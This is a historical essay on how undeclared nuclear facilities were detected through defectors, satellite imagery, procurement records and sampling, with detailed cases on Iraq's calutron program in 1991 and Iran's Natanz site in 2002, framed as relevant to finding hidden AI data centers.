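# Human sources and overhead imagery in finding secret nuclear sites, and what the record implies for hidden AI data centers

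## How a secret nuclear site can be found

Several governments have secretly built plants to make material for nuclear weapons, and since the 1940s spies, exiles, photo analysts and inspectors have found many of them. An undeclared site is a facility that a state had to report to inspectors, or would have to report under an agreement, and did not. For nuclear plants, the inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that checks whether states keep their commitments not to use civil nuclear technology to make weapons. The record of these discoveries also bears on whether outsiders could find a large AI data center that its owner wanted to hide.

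### Why searchers look for the material

The core of a nuclear weapon is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two main fissile materials. Once a state has enough of either, the rest of the work is easy to hide. In MIT News' *Explained*, Scott Kemp, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, says a weapon could be assembled in "an office building, underground facility, or even in a big kitchen." Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, give this as the reason monitoring has long concentrated on the production of the material. The finished material is also hard to find. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 National Academies study for the US government, says that a building the size of a house could hold enough for hundreds of weapons, and that instruments detect the material's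 radiation only within about 100 metres, even when it is unshielded.

Production is different, because it takes large plants, many people and years. There are two routes.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The National Academies calculate that 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contain 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, and that a plant recovering about half of it produces 4 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a first weapon, so one bomb requires a little over six tonnes of natural uranium. Modern plants enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, thin upright cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One centrifuge does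 very little enrichment, so operators link thousands of them together.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so operators make it by running uranium fuel in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. They then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's figure for a first weapon is eight kilograms of plutonium.

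From outside, the two routes look nothing alike. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for ten weapons a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and that heat has to go into a river, the sea or the air, where infrared sensors on satellites can register it. A centrifuge plant with the same yearly output in weapons needs, by the same study's estimate, some 10,000 machines on 10,000 square metres of floor, and draws about 300 kilowatts. Plenty of warehouses and office blocks are that big and use that much. The reactor's heat is roughly eight hundred times the centrifuge plant's electricity. (Older enrichment methods, including the calutrons that Iraq built, are much easier to detect.)

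The study describes hiding plutonium production as practically impossible. That may be too confident. Heat reveals a reactor only once it is running. Before then, searchers must rely on its shape and surroundings, which a builder can disguise.

### What inspectors could visit

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept comprehensive safeguards agreements. Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that the state reports all its nuclear material and lists all its nuclear facilities, and the IAEA verifies the report. Routine inspections cover only "strategic points," which the IAEA describes as the places through which nuclear material should flow. An inspector on a routine visit could measure the uranium in one building but have no right to enter the building next door.

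The agreements allowed special inspections elsewhere if the IAEA found a state's information inadequate, but before 1991 the agency in practice checked what states had chosen to declare. The agreements also required a state to submit a plant's design "as early as possible before" nuclear material went in. That wording allowed a government to build for years without telling the agency and without clearly breaching its agreement.

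The discovery of Iraq's hidden program in 1991, and doubts about North Korea's declarations soon afterwards, ended that way of working. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page says safeguards had worked well on declared material, but the agency "was not well-equipped to detect undeclared nuclear material." In February 1992 its Board of Governors decided that states must hand over a facility's design as soon as they decide to build it. The Board also affirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) disputes that the older agreements gave the agency that power, and calls this reading of them revisionist.

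The larger change came in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state may accept or refuse. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They may also take samples at places the state never declared.

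By 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, 138 of them with comprehensive agreements. For 75 states the agency has drawn its "broader conclusion," which in effect means it finds no sign of undeclared material anywhere in the country. It was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Some of the countries that worry other governments most do not apply the protocol. Iran stopped applying it in 2021. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA now watches it mainly by satellite. Saudi Arabia has not signed the protocol, and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reported in November 2026 that a planned agreement with Washington would allow short-notice visits only to declared sites.

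Even with wider access, inspectors need a person or some other source to point them to a place. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its Board in December 1991 that no inspectorate could roam a whole country in a blind search.

### The kinds of evidence

Human sources are people with inside knowledge, such as spies, defectors, exiles, whistleblowers and workers whom inspectors interview. They can explain what happens inside a building and what its managers intend, which overhead imagery cannot show. Secret production also creates many potential sources. South Africa's weapons program reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life, though never more than 300 at once, and the National Academies put the minimum for any such program at several hundred. A single employee who talks may be enough to expose a site. But a government can divide the work so that few employees understand it,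 and people who come forward may do so for rank, money or a political cause. Kemp warns that traditional intelligence can be unreliable in closed societies like North Korea.

Stolen papers and photographs should be counted separately, because analysts can examine them even if they distrust the person who supplied them. A burglar or a hacker may also have taken them without an insider's help, so how they were obtained is part of the evidence.

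Overhead imagery, meaning pictures from satellites or aircraft, shows construction well. It shows a building's size, when digging began, and the fences, power lines and cooling equipment, and analysts can use archived pictures to trace the site's history. Ordinary pictures don't show what is inside a building. American analysts who had little but imagery to go on in Mao's China identified the enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, but still judged that it would not operate for another three years. The plant had made the uranium for that test. Inspectors now use imagery routinely too. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, when it also made nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground.

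Intercepted communications can link a ministry to a contractor, or a contractor to a valley nobody had suspected. Interception depends on people talking carelessly, and a small, disciplined group may not. What the speakers say may also be part of a cover story. Outsiders can seldom assess this evidence because governments rarely publish it.

Purchasing records can show that someone is acquiring equipment for a nuclear program. Centrifuges need special steels, pumps and electrical equipment, and states that cannot make these at home must order them abroad, often through front companies. But much of the equipment also has innocent uses, and an invoice may give the address of a trading office hundreds of kilometres from the plant. Allison and Herzog add that 3D printing of centrifuge parts could leave fewer records to find, because a state that makes its own rotors needs fewer foreign orders.

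Environmental samples come closest to proof. Inspectors wipe a wall or the inside of a tank with filter paper, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles that stick to it. The National Academies judge it highly likely that such sampling would expose any significant enrichment or reprocessing at a suspect site. Finding an unknown site by sampling is harder, especially if it enriches uranium. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a gas that is hard to trap. A 1999 study by experts from 26 IAEA member states estimated that instruments could detect it more than 100 kilometres downwind of a small plant, and that 26 stations would probably detect such a plant within the most likely parts of a million square kilometres of the Middle East. A centrifuge plant that makes 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year might release between 0.01 gram and 1 gram. Even at 1 gram, the same 26 stations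 would cover only a tiny fraction of the area. Kemp's review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detection at a distance, partly because simple countermeasures defeat such detection.

### From cue to disclosure

A secret site is found in stages, and each stage may depend on different evidence. Suppose a customs officer abroad notices that a maker of farm pumps in Karsova, an invented country, has ordered forty tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that suits centrifuge rotors but is far too expensive for farm pumps. The order is the *cue*, the first piece of information that makes someone look at a particular place or activity, but it does not show where a centrifuge plant might be.

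*Location* takes another six months. Eavesdroppers hear a driver complain about the road to a depot outside the town of Lesk. A satellite archive already holds pictures of the depot, which show a hall 120 metres long and a double fence. Builders had started on the hall three years earlier, and analysts could have looked at it in that time but had no reason to.

*Identification* means establishing what a known building or tunnel is for. Overhead images cannot settle this, because the hall they show might contain missiles or pumps. For example, suppose an electrician who wired the hall leaves the country and describes long rows of upright cylinders, which could be centrifuges for enriching uranium. She may be mistaken, or lying to get a visa, so intelligence officers look for *confirmation*, which is independent evidence that the identification is right. They brief the IAEA, whose inspectors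 enter the hall and find particles of enriched uranium on a wipe from a ventilation duct.

*Disclosure* is the moment when the public or the inspectors learn of the site. In Karsova it happens twice. The inspectors learn of the site before they take their sample, and the public learns fourteen months later, when an exile group shows a satellite picture at a press conference. Real cases are less orderly. Analysts sometimes identify a building before anyone outside their office has asked about it, and sometimes confirmation never comes.

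### Who was first, and at what

The famous cases suggest a simple rule, that imagery mostly confirms what insiders first reveal. Whether Karsova fits the rule depends on what "first reveal" means. The rule holds if the phrase means telling the public, which the exiles did first, or establishing what the site was for, which the electrician did. It fails if the phrase means raising suspicion inside a government, because that suspicion came first from a customs officer with an order form, not from an insider or from imagery.

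On 14 August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed a secret facility at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. But the US government had reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's clandestine activities nearly three months earlier (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance*). The press conference informed the public, but it is not evidence of who first became suspicious, or how.

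Publicity can also mislead by understating the role of human sources. The National Academies suggest that a government whose first suspicion came from a sensitive source could use commercial satellite photographs to establish the location and make its case for an inspection. The audience would see the photographs but not hear of the informant, so many cases that publicly appear to rest on imagery may have begun with human sources.

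Expert opinion does not settle the matter. The same study calls human intelligence the surest method for finding hidden stocks of weapons or material. But for hidden production, which most of the famous cases involve, it names satellites and other technical means as the main tool and treats human sources as a supplement. That ranking contradicts the rule. Kemp says the most powerful insights into Iran have come from traditional intelligence and not from IAEA inspections, but traditional intelligence includes intercepts as well as informants. Both are general judgments, and neither rests on a count of who supplied what at each stage.

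Such a count includes only sites that were eventually discovered. The Academies' study found that US intelligence had noticed every known weapons program fairly early, but this finding leaves out any program that is still unknown. Nobody can say which kind of evidence would have exposed a plant that was never discovered.

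## Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment plants, 1991

Iraq came close to having a secret uranium enrichment plant. Through the 1980s it prepared to enrich uranium with calutrons, magnetic machines that the United States had stopped using to make bomb material after the Second World War. American intelligence apparently did not know of the effort until 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let inspectors in. A defector then explained what the plants were for. American aircraft had already bombed the largest one, although analysts had misjudged what it made.

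### How a calutron works

A calutron uses a magnet to sort atoms by weight. Ernest Lawrence invented it at the University of California in the early 1940s, and calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Operators feed uranium vapor into a small box, where electrons from a hot filament knock an electron off some of the atoms, turning them into positively charged ions. A high voltage pulls the ions through a slit into a vacuum chamber between the poles of an electromagnet, where the magnetic field bends their paths into circles that are wider for heavier ions.

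An ion with charge q that crosses a voltage V gains energy qV, so an ion of mass m reaches the speed v at which ½mv² = qV. A magnetic field of strength B pushes it sideways with a force qvB, and the ion follows the circle on which that force equals mv²/r. Eliminating v gives the radius:

r = (1/B) × √(2mV/q)

Both isotopes have the same charge and pass through the same voltage and magnetic field, so only their mass makes their paths differ. At 35,000 volts, the nominal figure for Iraq's machines, and in a field of 0.416 tesla, uranium-238 ions follow a circle with a radius of 100 centimetres. For uranium-235, the radius is 100 × √(235/238), or 99.37 centimetres. After half a circle, the ions are one diameter from the slit, which is 200 centimetres for uranium-238 and 198.74 for uranium-235. The beams therefore land 1.26 centimetres apart, each in its own graphite pocket. *The origin of Iraq's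 nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) gets the same distance by multiplying the radius by 3/238.

In practice, ions leave the slit at slightly different angles, and in a simple uniform field the two beams overlap unless every ion starts within about 6.4 degrees of the center line. The ions also repel one another, so raising the current collects more uranium but spreads the beams and separates the isotopes less well. Oak Ridge dealt with this by enriching in two stages. Large "alpha" machines enriched the uranium to between 10 and 30 percent uranium-235, and smaller "beta" machines took that product to about 90 percent. Iraq planned to do the same.

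Each beam produces very little uranium-235. A beam of 150 milliamperes, the design figure for Iraq's production machines, carries about 9 × 10¹⁷ ions a second, of which only 0.7 percent are uranium-235. Running day and night, it delivers a little under a quarter of a gram of uranium-235 a day. Collecting the IAEA's 25 kilograms for a first weapon would take some 300 such beams running for a year without a pause. But the machines have to stop for cleaning, because about 90 percent of the uranium misses the pockets and coats the inside. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* (Albright and Hibbs, 1991) describes a typical cycle as 40 days of running and then a week of maintenance, in which workers lift out a ten-ton chamber with a crane and scrub it with nitric acid to recover the uranium.

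### Why analysts had discounted the method

After World War II, the United States found that gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, was cheaper. It closed most of the Oak Ridge calutrons and published their designs, assuming nobody would use them again to make bombs. American analysts still thought so in 1990. They judged calutrons slow and inefficient and expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). Iraq was developing centrifuges as well as calutrons, with German help and imported steel, so the analysts kept finding evidence of a centrifuge program that was real but only part of Iraq's enrichment effort.

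It was a mistake to judge electromagnetic enrichment by its cost. In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), Leslie Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams, warns against discounting any method and points out that computers and modern magnet technology could transform this one if low cost was not the main aim. Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, including large hydroelectric stations that stood idle much of the time. It had few engineers with experience of fast-spinning machinery, but calutrons are large and stationary. The components were not on export control lists. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the British-trained physicist who ran the program, later wrote that a 1981 comparison of methods had favored calutrons for similar reasons. The designs were in libraries, and Iraq could build the prototypes itself. Diffusion would have needed about 3,500 stages and a barrier that Iraq would have had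 to invent.

At least one American laboratory had foreseen this. In 1982 a report from Los Alamos suggested that calutrons might attract a country with cash, spare electricity and a large labor force. The report listed 20 countries that had done research on calutrons, but Iraq was not one of them.

Iraq's foreign purchases offered another chance to detect the program. In 1989 US Customs seized 27 large vacuum pumps bound for Iraq, and experts guessed that they were for enrichment but did not connect them with calutrons. The following year Iraq received four high-voltage power supplies from a company in New York State, which Customs had approved without a review. A European foundry cast the iron cores for the magnets. Iraq's State Electric Establishment had ordered them in a crude shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi workshops machined them into their final shape.

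### Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

Iraq chose calutrons as its main route to enriched uranium in late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. It developed them at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center south of Baghdad that it had declared to the IAEA. Inspectors went there twice a year but visited little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Jafar's staff raised the current of their ion sources from 0.5 milliamperes to 150.

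In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris about 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. Iraqi builders then used the same plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, some 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad. Each plant was to hold 70 large separators and 20 small ones. Tarmiya was meant to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997). Erkman and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of about 14 kilograms. Two of the inspectors thought 15 to 30 kilograms possible if everything worked as designed.

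In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, the inspectors Davis and Kay (1992) estimate that the whole nuclear program, including the work on centrifuges and weapons, employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. They put Tarmiya alone at $2 billion to $3 billion. Albright, who had access to later Iraqi declarations, says only that five enrichment methods together cost more than $1 billion, so the early figures may be too high. Even in a program half that size, thousands of people would have known something they could disclose. Yet the first insider known to have told American officials about the calutrons did so only after the war.

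Despite this effort, Iraq produced very little enriched uranium. It began installing separators at Tarmiya in January 1990, at about one a month. When the bombing started a year later, eight were running and 17 were being assembled. In one of the eight, the ion sources were approaching 100 milliamperes and were available 15 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in the design. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium in total, enriched to 4 percent on average. That contains 24 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of the amount needed for a first weapon. Iraq had enriched uranium above 10 percent only in batches of less than a gram.

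Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright similarly estimated 1992 at the earliest if Iraq could find low-enriched uranium to feed into the machines, which it never did, and 1993 or later otherwise. Davis and Kay were impressed by the engineering but say nobody knows whether all 70 separators would have worked.

### What the pictures of Tarmiya showed

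During the war, analysts knew of Tarmiya from imagery and suspected it, but they misidentified it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory.

A well-guarded perimeter might have drawn attention to Tarmiya sooner. Davis and Kay write that the plant had no military defense systems and no "multiple exterior fences," which doesn't rule out a single fence. The inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so guards could stop people long before they reached the buildings. A 30-kilovolt underground line brought power from a major substation several kilometres away. On the site, more buried cables ran from a 175-megawatt substation to the transformers beside the main hall.

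Davis and Kay blame the failure mainly on experts who had not considered that any country might use calutrons. They do not say that Iraq buried the cables to fool satellites or that the lack of fences misled anyone, though both are reasonable guesses. A buried cable is also harder to bomb, and Jafar's rules for choosing production sites concern air attack, sabotage and the supply of workers. He does not mention concealment from satellites.

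The plant's electricity supply should have revealed it. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 metres, and two buildings beside it held 132 transformers of one megawatt each. Per square metre of floor, that is more than four hundred times the power that the National Academies estimate for a centrifuge plant. No centrifuge plant or missile factory would need so much. But the transformers stood indoors, behind rows of doors, where a satellite could not count them. The plant's heat would have shown in infrared images only at full production, and with eight separators running it was far from that. An intelligence official told Albright and Hibbs that either the agencies had blundered and overlooked the plant, or Iraq had not yet reached large-scale production, and both seem to be true.

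### What the bombs hit and missed

Coalition aircraft wrecked Tuwaitha, hitting every important building directly. The first attack on Tarmiya came almost by chance early in the war, when an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to carry equipment out. Analysts concluded that the building mattered, but they didn't know why. Large air raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, where imagery showed identical buildings. Matching the two sites was a success for imagery, and analysts did it without knowing what went on inside.

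The raids missed much of the program. At Tarmiya, the smaller separation building was undamaged. Iraqi crews had moved much of the calutron equipment to hiding places, and at the height of the bombing they took highly enriched reactor fuel from Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. The program's records and nearly all its scientists survived, as did Al Atheer, the center for designing and making the weapon. The inspectors had Iraq blow up Al Atheer's production buildings in 1992.

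### From the hostages to the trucks

The earliest hint of Iraq's calutrons may have come before the war, from particles that American officials collected from Western hostages. Iraq had held the hostages near nuclear sites and released them in December 1990. The claim rests on one anonymous official, who told Albright and Hibbs that the particles gave evidence of calutron activity. Calutrons leave behind uranium with extremely little uranium-235, which is a recognizable trace, but the officials would not say whether they had found it. Analysts did not consider the particles conclusive.

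On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and authorized the IAEA to inspect suspected sites as well as declared ones. Governments began to give the inspectors intelligence, which the agency's directors had previously refused to accept. Iraq replied on 18 April that it had no material usable in weapons.

The first team arrived on 14 May. At Tuwaitha it found buildings without equipment, and signs that after the bombing someone had demolished some of them further and spread rubble over the traces. At Tarmiya, Iraqi officials said the plant had made electrical transformers. The inspectors saw that it had needed a huge supply of electricity and had rows of identical distribution cabinets that did not fit this story. They took photographs and ruled out centrifuges and missiles, but left without knowing what the plant was for.

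While the inspectors were in Iraq, a young Iraqi engineer fled the country. He had trained abroad and returned in May 1990 to try to get his family out, but the government put him to work in the nuclear program. He told American officials that the program used calutrons, and he knew many of the sites.

Soon after the first inspection team left, satellite photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. Over the following weeks, observers saw more than 20 such objects on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxes under tarpaulins. At about the same time, veterans of the American wartime calutron project studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the discs now made sense as the poles of calutron magnets.

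Davis and Kay say the defector's testimony made the puzzle "much easier" to piece together, but they don't say it would have been impossible to solve without him. The inspectors had noticed the electrical supply on their own, and a calutron veteran might have recognized the plant from their photographs. It is less clear that anyone would have thought to show the photographs to a calutron veteran if the defector had not named the method.

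From then on the inspectors were looking for the magnets, and they used imagery to decide where to go. On 23 June a team led by Kay went to a military camp at Abu Gharaib, where intelligence had located the equipment. Guards kept the team out, but the inspectors could photograph boxes through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving. When Iraq let them in three days later, the camp was empty. Satellite imagery had identified the right site, but the inspectors had given notice of their visit, and Iraq used the delay to remove the equipment.

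The inspectors gave no notice on 28 June, when they drove up to a transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw a convoy leaving by the back. Davis and Kay put it at about 100 trucks, Albright and Hibbs at 60 to 80. Two inspectors raced around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it from the roadside. Iraqis fired shots and searched the inspectors, who kept the film. The crews had left some of the magnets uncovered in their hurry, so the photographs provided the confirmation that satellite pictures could not.

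### Iraq's admission, and what samples could test

Iraq still took more than a week to give in. A UN delegation that included the IAEA's Hans Blix went to Baghdad but got no immediate result. On 7 July, with the Security Council threatening tighter sanctions, Iraq handed over a declaration. (Davis and Kay date the admission to May in one passage, but Thorne's chronology and Albright and Hibbs give July.) In it, Iraq listed calutrons, centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and insisted that all were for civilian use. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Inspectors reached Ash Sharqat on 15 July. In the desert they found magnets that Iraqi crews had tried to blow up, but the iron was too thick.

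Because Iraq had made its declaration under pressure, inspectors needed to check it. According to a United Nations document, they visited the workshops that had made the separator parts and found that the possible rate of production matched the amount of equipment Iraq had declared. They also collected soil, dust and pieces of buildings. Donohue and Zeisler (1992), two scientists who worked on the samples, explain that the laboratory had to apply or develop new methods for such material.

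The samples from four places in and around Tuwaitha contained uranium enriched to 93 percent, with a different isotopic make-up from the fuel that France had supplied, according to the United Nations report on the October inspection. If Iraq had made it, the calutrons were far more advanced than anyone had admitted. According to the next United Nations report, Iraq denied ever making any such uranium, and the IAEA was still investigating in December 1991. The particles showed that the uranium had been there but could not show that a calutron had made it. Albright concluded years later that Iraq's enrichment plants had still been far from producing highly enriched uranium when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The IAEA adopted environmental sampling as an inspection measure in 1996, partly because of its experience in Iraq.

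Human sources remained important after July. In September an inspection team found the weapons program's records in central Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days to get the papers back. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and even the room, but Davis and Kay say the target had been known for some time. The documents proved that Iraq had been designing a bomb, which it still denied. In 1995, after four years of inspections, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, which led to the disclosure of a crash program to make a weapon from the safeguarded reactor fuel.

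### Where the defector was wrong

In June 1991 newspapers reported that Iraq had secretly made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and some attributed the figure to the engineer who had fled in May. The figure was far too high. By mid-July the inspectors' best estimate was 3 kilograms at most, and they reached even that only by assuming that the calutrons at Tuwaitha had run continuously, at a very high rate, for at least two years. The uranium that Iraq eventually declared from Tarmiya was not highly enriched.

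American officials told Albright and Hibbs that the engineer had no first-hand knowledge of output. One compared him to a car assembly-line worker who fits a single part and vouches for the car's top speed. He may not deserve all the blame for his figure, because it reached the public through leaks from an administration that was pressing for action against Saddam Hussein. Another leaked figure, 12 kilograms, came from a worst-case intelligence estimate, not from him. According to the New York Times, he had also described a vast array of machines ready to start making bomb-grade uranium, when only eight were running.

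He also understated the program's strength, if Davis and Kay are right. He said that it lacked depth in skilled staff, but they interviewed its engineers and physicists at length and thought them excellent. Inspectors could confirm the part he was best placed to know: which enrichment method Iraq used, that the pilot work was at Tuwaitha, and that Tarmiya was the production plant.

### The question at CERN

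The physicist André Gsponer says he had worked out Iraq's interest in calutrons twelve years earlier. In the spring of 1979 he was working on an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. The experiment's central piece was an unusual magnet more than four metres across. Klaus Freudenreich, the physicist in charge of the magnet, told him that an Iraqi engineer had come to ask in detail how it was built. The engineer said that Jafar, who had worked with Freudenreich at CERN, had sent him, and that Iraq was thinking of using such a magnet to store energy.

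That made no sense to Gsponer, because storing energy would take a superconducting magnet and this one was conventional. The magnet had six wedge-shaped gaps, arranged like the missing slices of an orange, each with room for a calutron tank. He knew how Oak Ridge had arranged its calutrons to save steel, and he concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium.

Gsponer left CERN in 1980 to work on disarmament and drafted a paper for that year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One chapter discussed magnetic enrichment and noted that Iraq had "recently showed strong interest in the technology of large magnets." After reviewers saw the draft, Gsponer cut the chapter because he wanted a simpler paper and because he was afraid. Saboteurs had blown up reactor parts bound for Iraq, and someone had killed an Egyptian chemist who worked for the Iraqi program. The shortened version went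 to the heads of the delegations. *Science*, *Technology Review* and *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* all rejected it. Gsponer didn't tell the story publicly until 1995, through a Geneva newspaper.

CERN's response was hostile. Its director-general wrote that the engineer had received only published information and that Iraq had chosen a different design, which is true. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at the laboratory, said the link with Iraq's calutrons was made up and the magnet's basic design had no conceivable use in them. An Israeli specialist in isotope separation was kinder about Gsponer's work but also thought the design would be very hard to adapt.

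None of this refutes the inference, since an engineer may inquire about a design that his superiors later reject. The inference also has some support from Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in the Iraqi program, who said in a 1999 interview that Iraq had obtained magnet-design software from CERN in the 1970s for its work on magnetic enrichment. Gsponer was probably right about the purpose of the visit. Erkman and colleagues go much further and argue that Western governments must have known about the calutrons all along and let Iraq continue. They base this on the size of the program and the politics of the war, and produce no document that shows it.

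The episode hardly counts as a warning. Eight years before Iraq hired a builder for Tarmiya, Gsponer had a clue to the method but no location. The newspaper that told his story in 1995 reported that his 1980 paper had specifically mentioned Iraq, but by his own account only the unpublished draft did. Because he had already removed the mention of Iraq, readers would not have learned about the engineer's visit even if one of the three journals had accepted the paper.

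## Natanz and the exile group's disclosure, 2002

Iran built its first large uranium enrichment plant near Natanz, a small town in the center of the country. On 14 August 2002, while the plant was still under construction, an exile group called the National Council of Resistance of Iran gave its location at a press conference in Washington. American agencies had probably been watching the site for months by then, and the exiles misdescribed it. Private analysts who had bought a satellite picture were the first to tell the public that it was probably a centrifuge plant. President George W. Bush later credited dissidents with exposing the site, and that became the usual account.

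### What the exiles announced

The council works closely with the People's Mojahedin, an armed movement that was then based in Iraq and that American and European governments listed as a terrorist group. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, the council's spokesman, Jafarzadeh (2002), placed the first site on the old highway from Kashan to Natanz, across from the village of Deh-Zireh and 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan. Two construction firms had started work there two years earlier, supposedly on a project to stop the spread of deserts. A front company called Kala-Electric handled the purchasing, and Jafarzadeh gave its Tehran street address and its director's name.

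He also passed on gossip that officials in the Kashan governor's office were furious because nobody would tell them what the project was, and that the deputy governor of the whole province had been turned away when visiting the site. He said a former prime minister had toured it earlier that month.

The second site, near Arak, was a plant for making heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. One type of reactor needs heavy water to run. Jafarzadeh said Iran had put the plant on a river bank because the process uses so much water. He again named the front company and gave its address.

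Much of this was right. Satellite pictures later showed large construction projects at both places, and Iran acknowledged them. Kala-Electric, which most writers spell Kalaye Electric, mattered more than the exiles seem to have realized. Albright (2007), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, lists it as a formerly secret site for centrifuge research. But the timetable was wrong. Jafarzadeh expected the buildings at Natanz to be finished in three months, but according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003), the full plant was not due to be finished until 2005.

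The group's biggest mistake was about the site's purpose. In his prepared remarks, Jafarzadeh did not say what Natanz would make. The next day, Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the exiles had described a "nuclear fuel production plant and research lab." A fuller version of the disclosure, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), also gives the purpose as making reactor fuel.

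In the nuclear industry, a fuel plant usually means a factory that takes uranium enriched elsewhere, presses it into pellets and loads the pellets into rods. It does no enrichment, so it cannot make material for a bomb. The phrase could loosely cover enrichment too, since most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Paul Kerr, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, allows for this looser meaning in *Exiles and Iran Intel* and calls the group "largely correct". Even so, the exiles identified the right site but did not say that it was for enriching uranium, which was the reason for alarm.

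### What American agencies already knew

Western officials told the journalist Mark Hibbs that American intelligence agencies and national laboratories had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz since about the end of 2001. Hibbs, who had written about Iraq's calutrons with Albright in 1991, reported this in the trade newsletter *NuclearFuel* on 23 December 2002. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes him in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). The suspicion was based partly on high-resolution reconnaissance pictures, supported by information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the article appeared, the IAEA received the exact coordinates of Natanz and Arak, and a handful of its staff in Vienna began to study both sites in commercial satellite images.

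If Hibbs's sources were right, the IAEA had the location by about June, weeks before the press conference. Gerami and Goldschmidt put the American briefing in May. Their account deserves some weight because Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time.

Statements by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, are harder to reconcile. The Associated Press (2002) reported him as saying that he had learned six months earlier that Iran was expanding its nuclear facilities. Lewis treats this as confirmation of Hibbs, but the reported statement mentions neither Natanz nor coordinates. In CNN's *Interview with Mohamed ElBaradei* (2002), broadcast on 13 December, he said of the two sites that the agency had "come to know about them in August" and had then bought imagery. Taken literally, this would mean that the exiles knew about the sites before the agency did, or at about the same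 time. He may have been speaking imprecisely on live television, or protecting a confidential briefing.

American officials were more emphatic, but they also had more to defend. In February 2004 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said it was "flat wrong" that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised his agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*, he was answering David Kay, the former inspector who had confronted the Iraqis at Abu Gharaib in 1991. Kay had since led the CIA's search for weapons in Iraq and had told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong" about them. Kay did not back down over Iran. In 2005 unnamed officials told *Newsweek* that classified reports from other sources had given policymakers all the group's major revelations before the group announced them.

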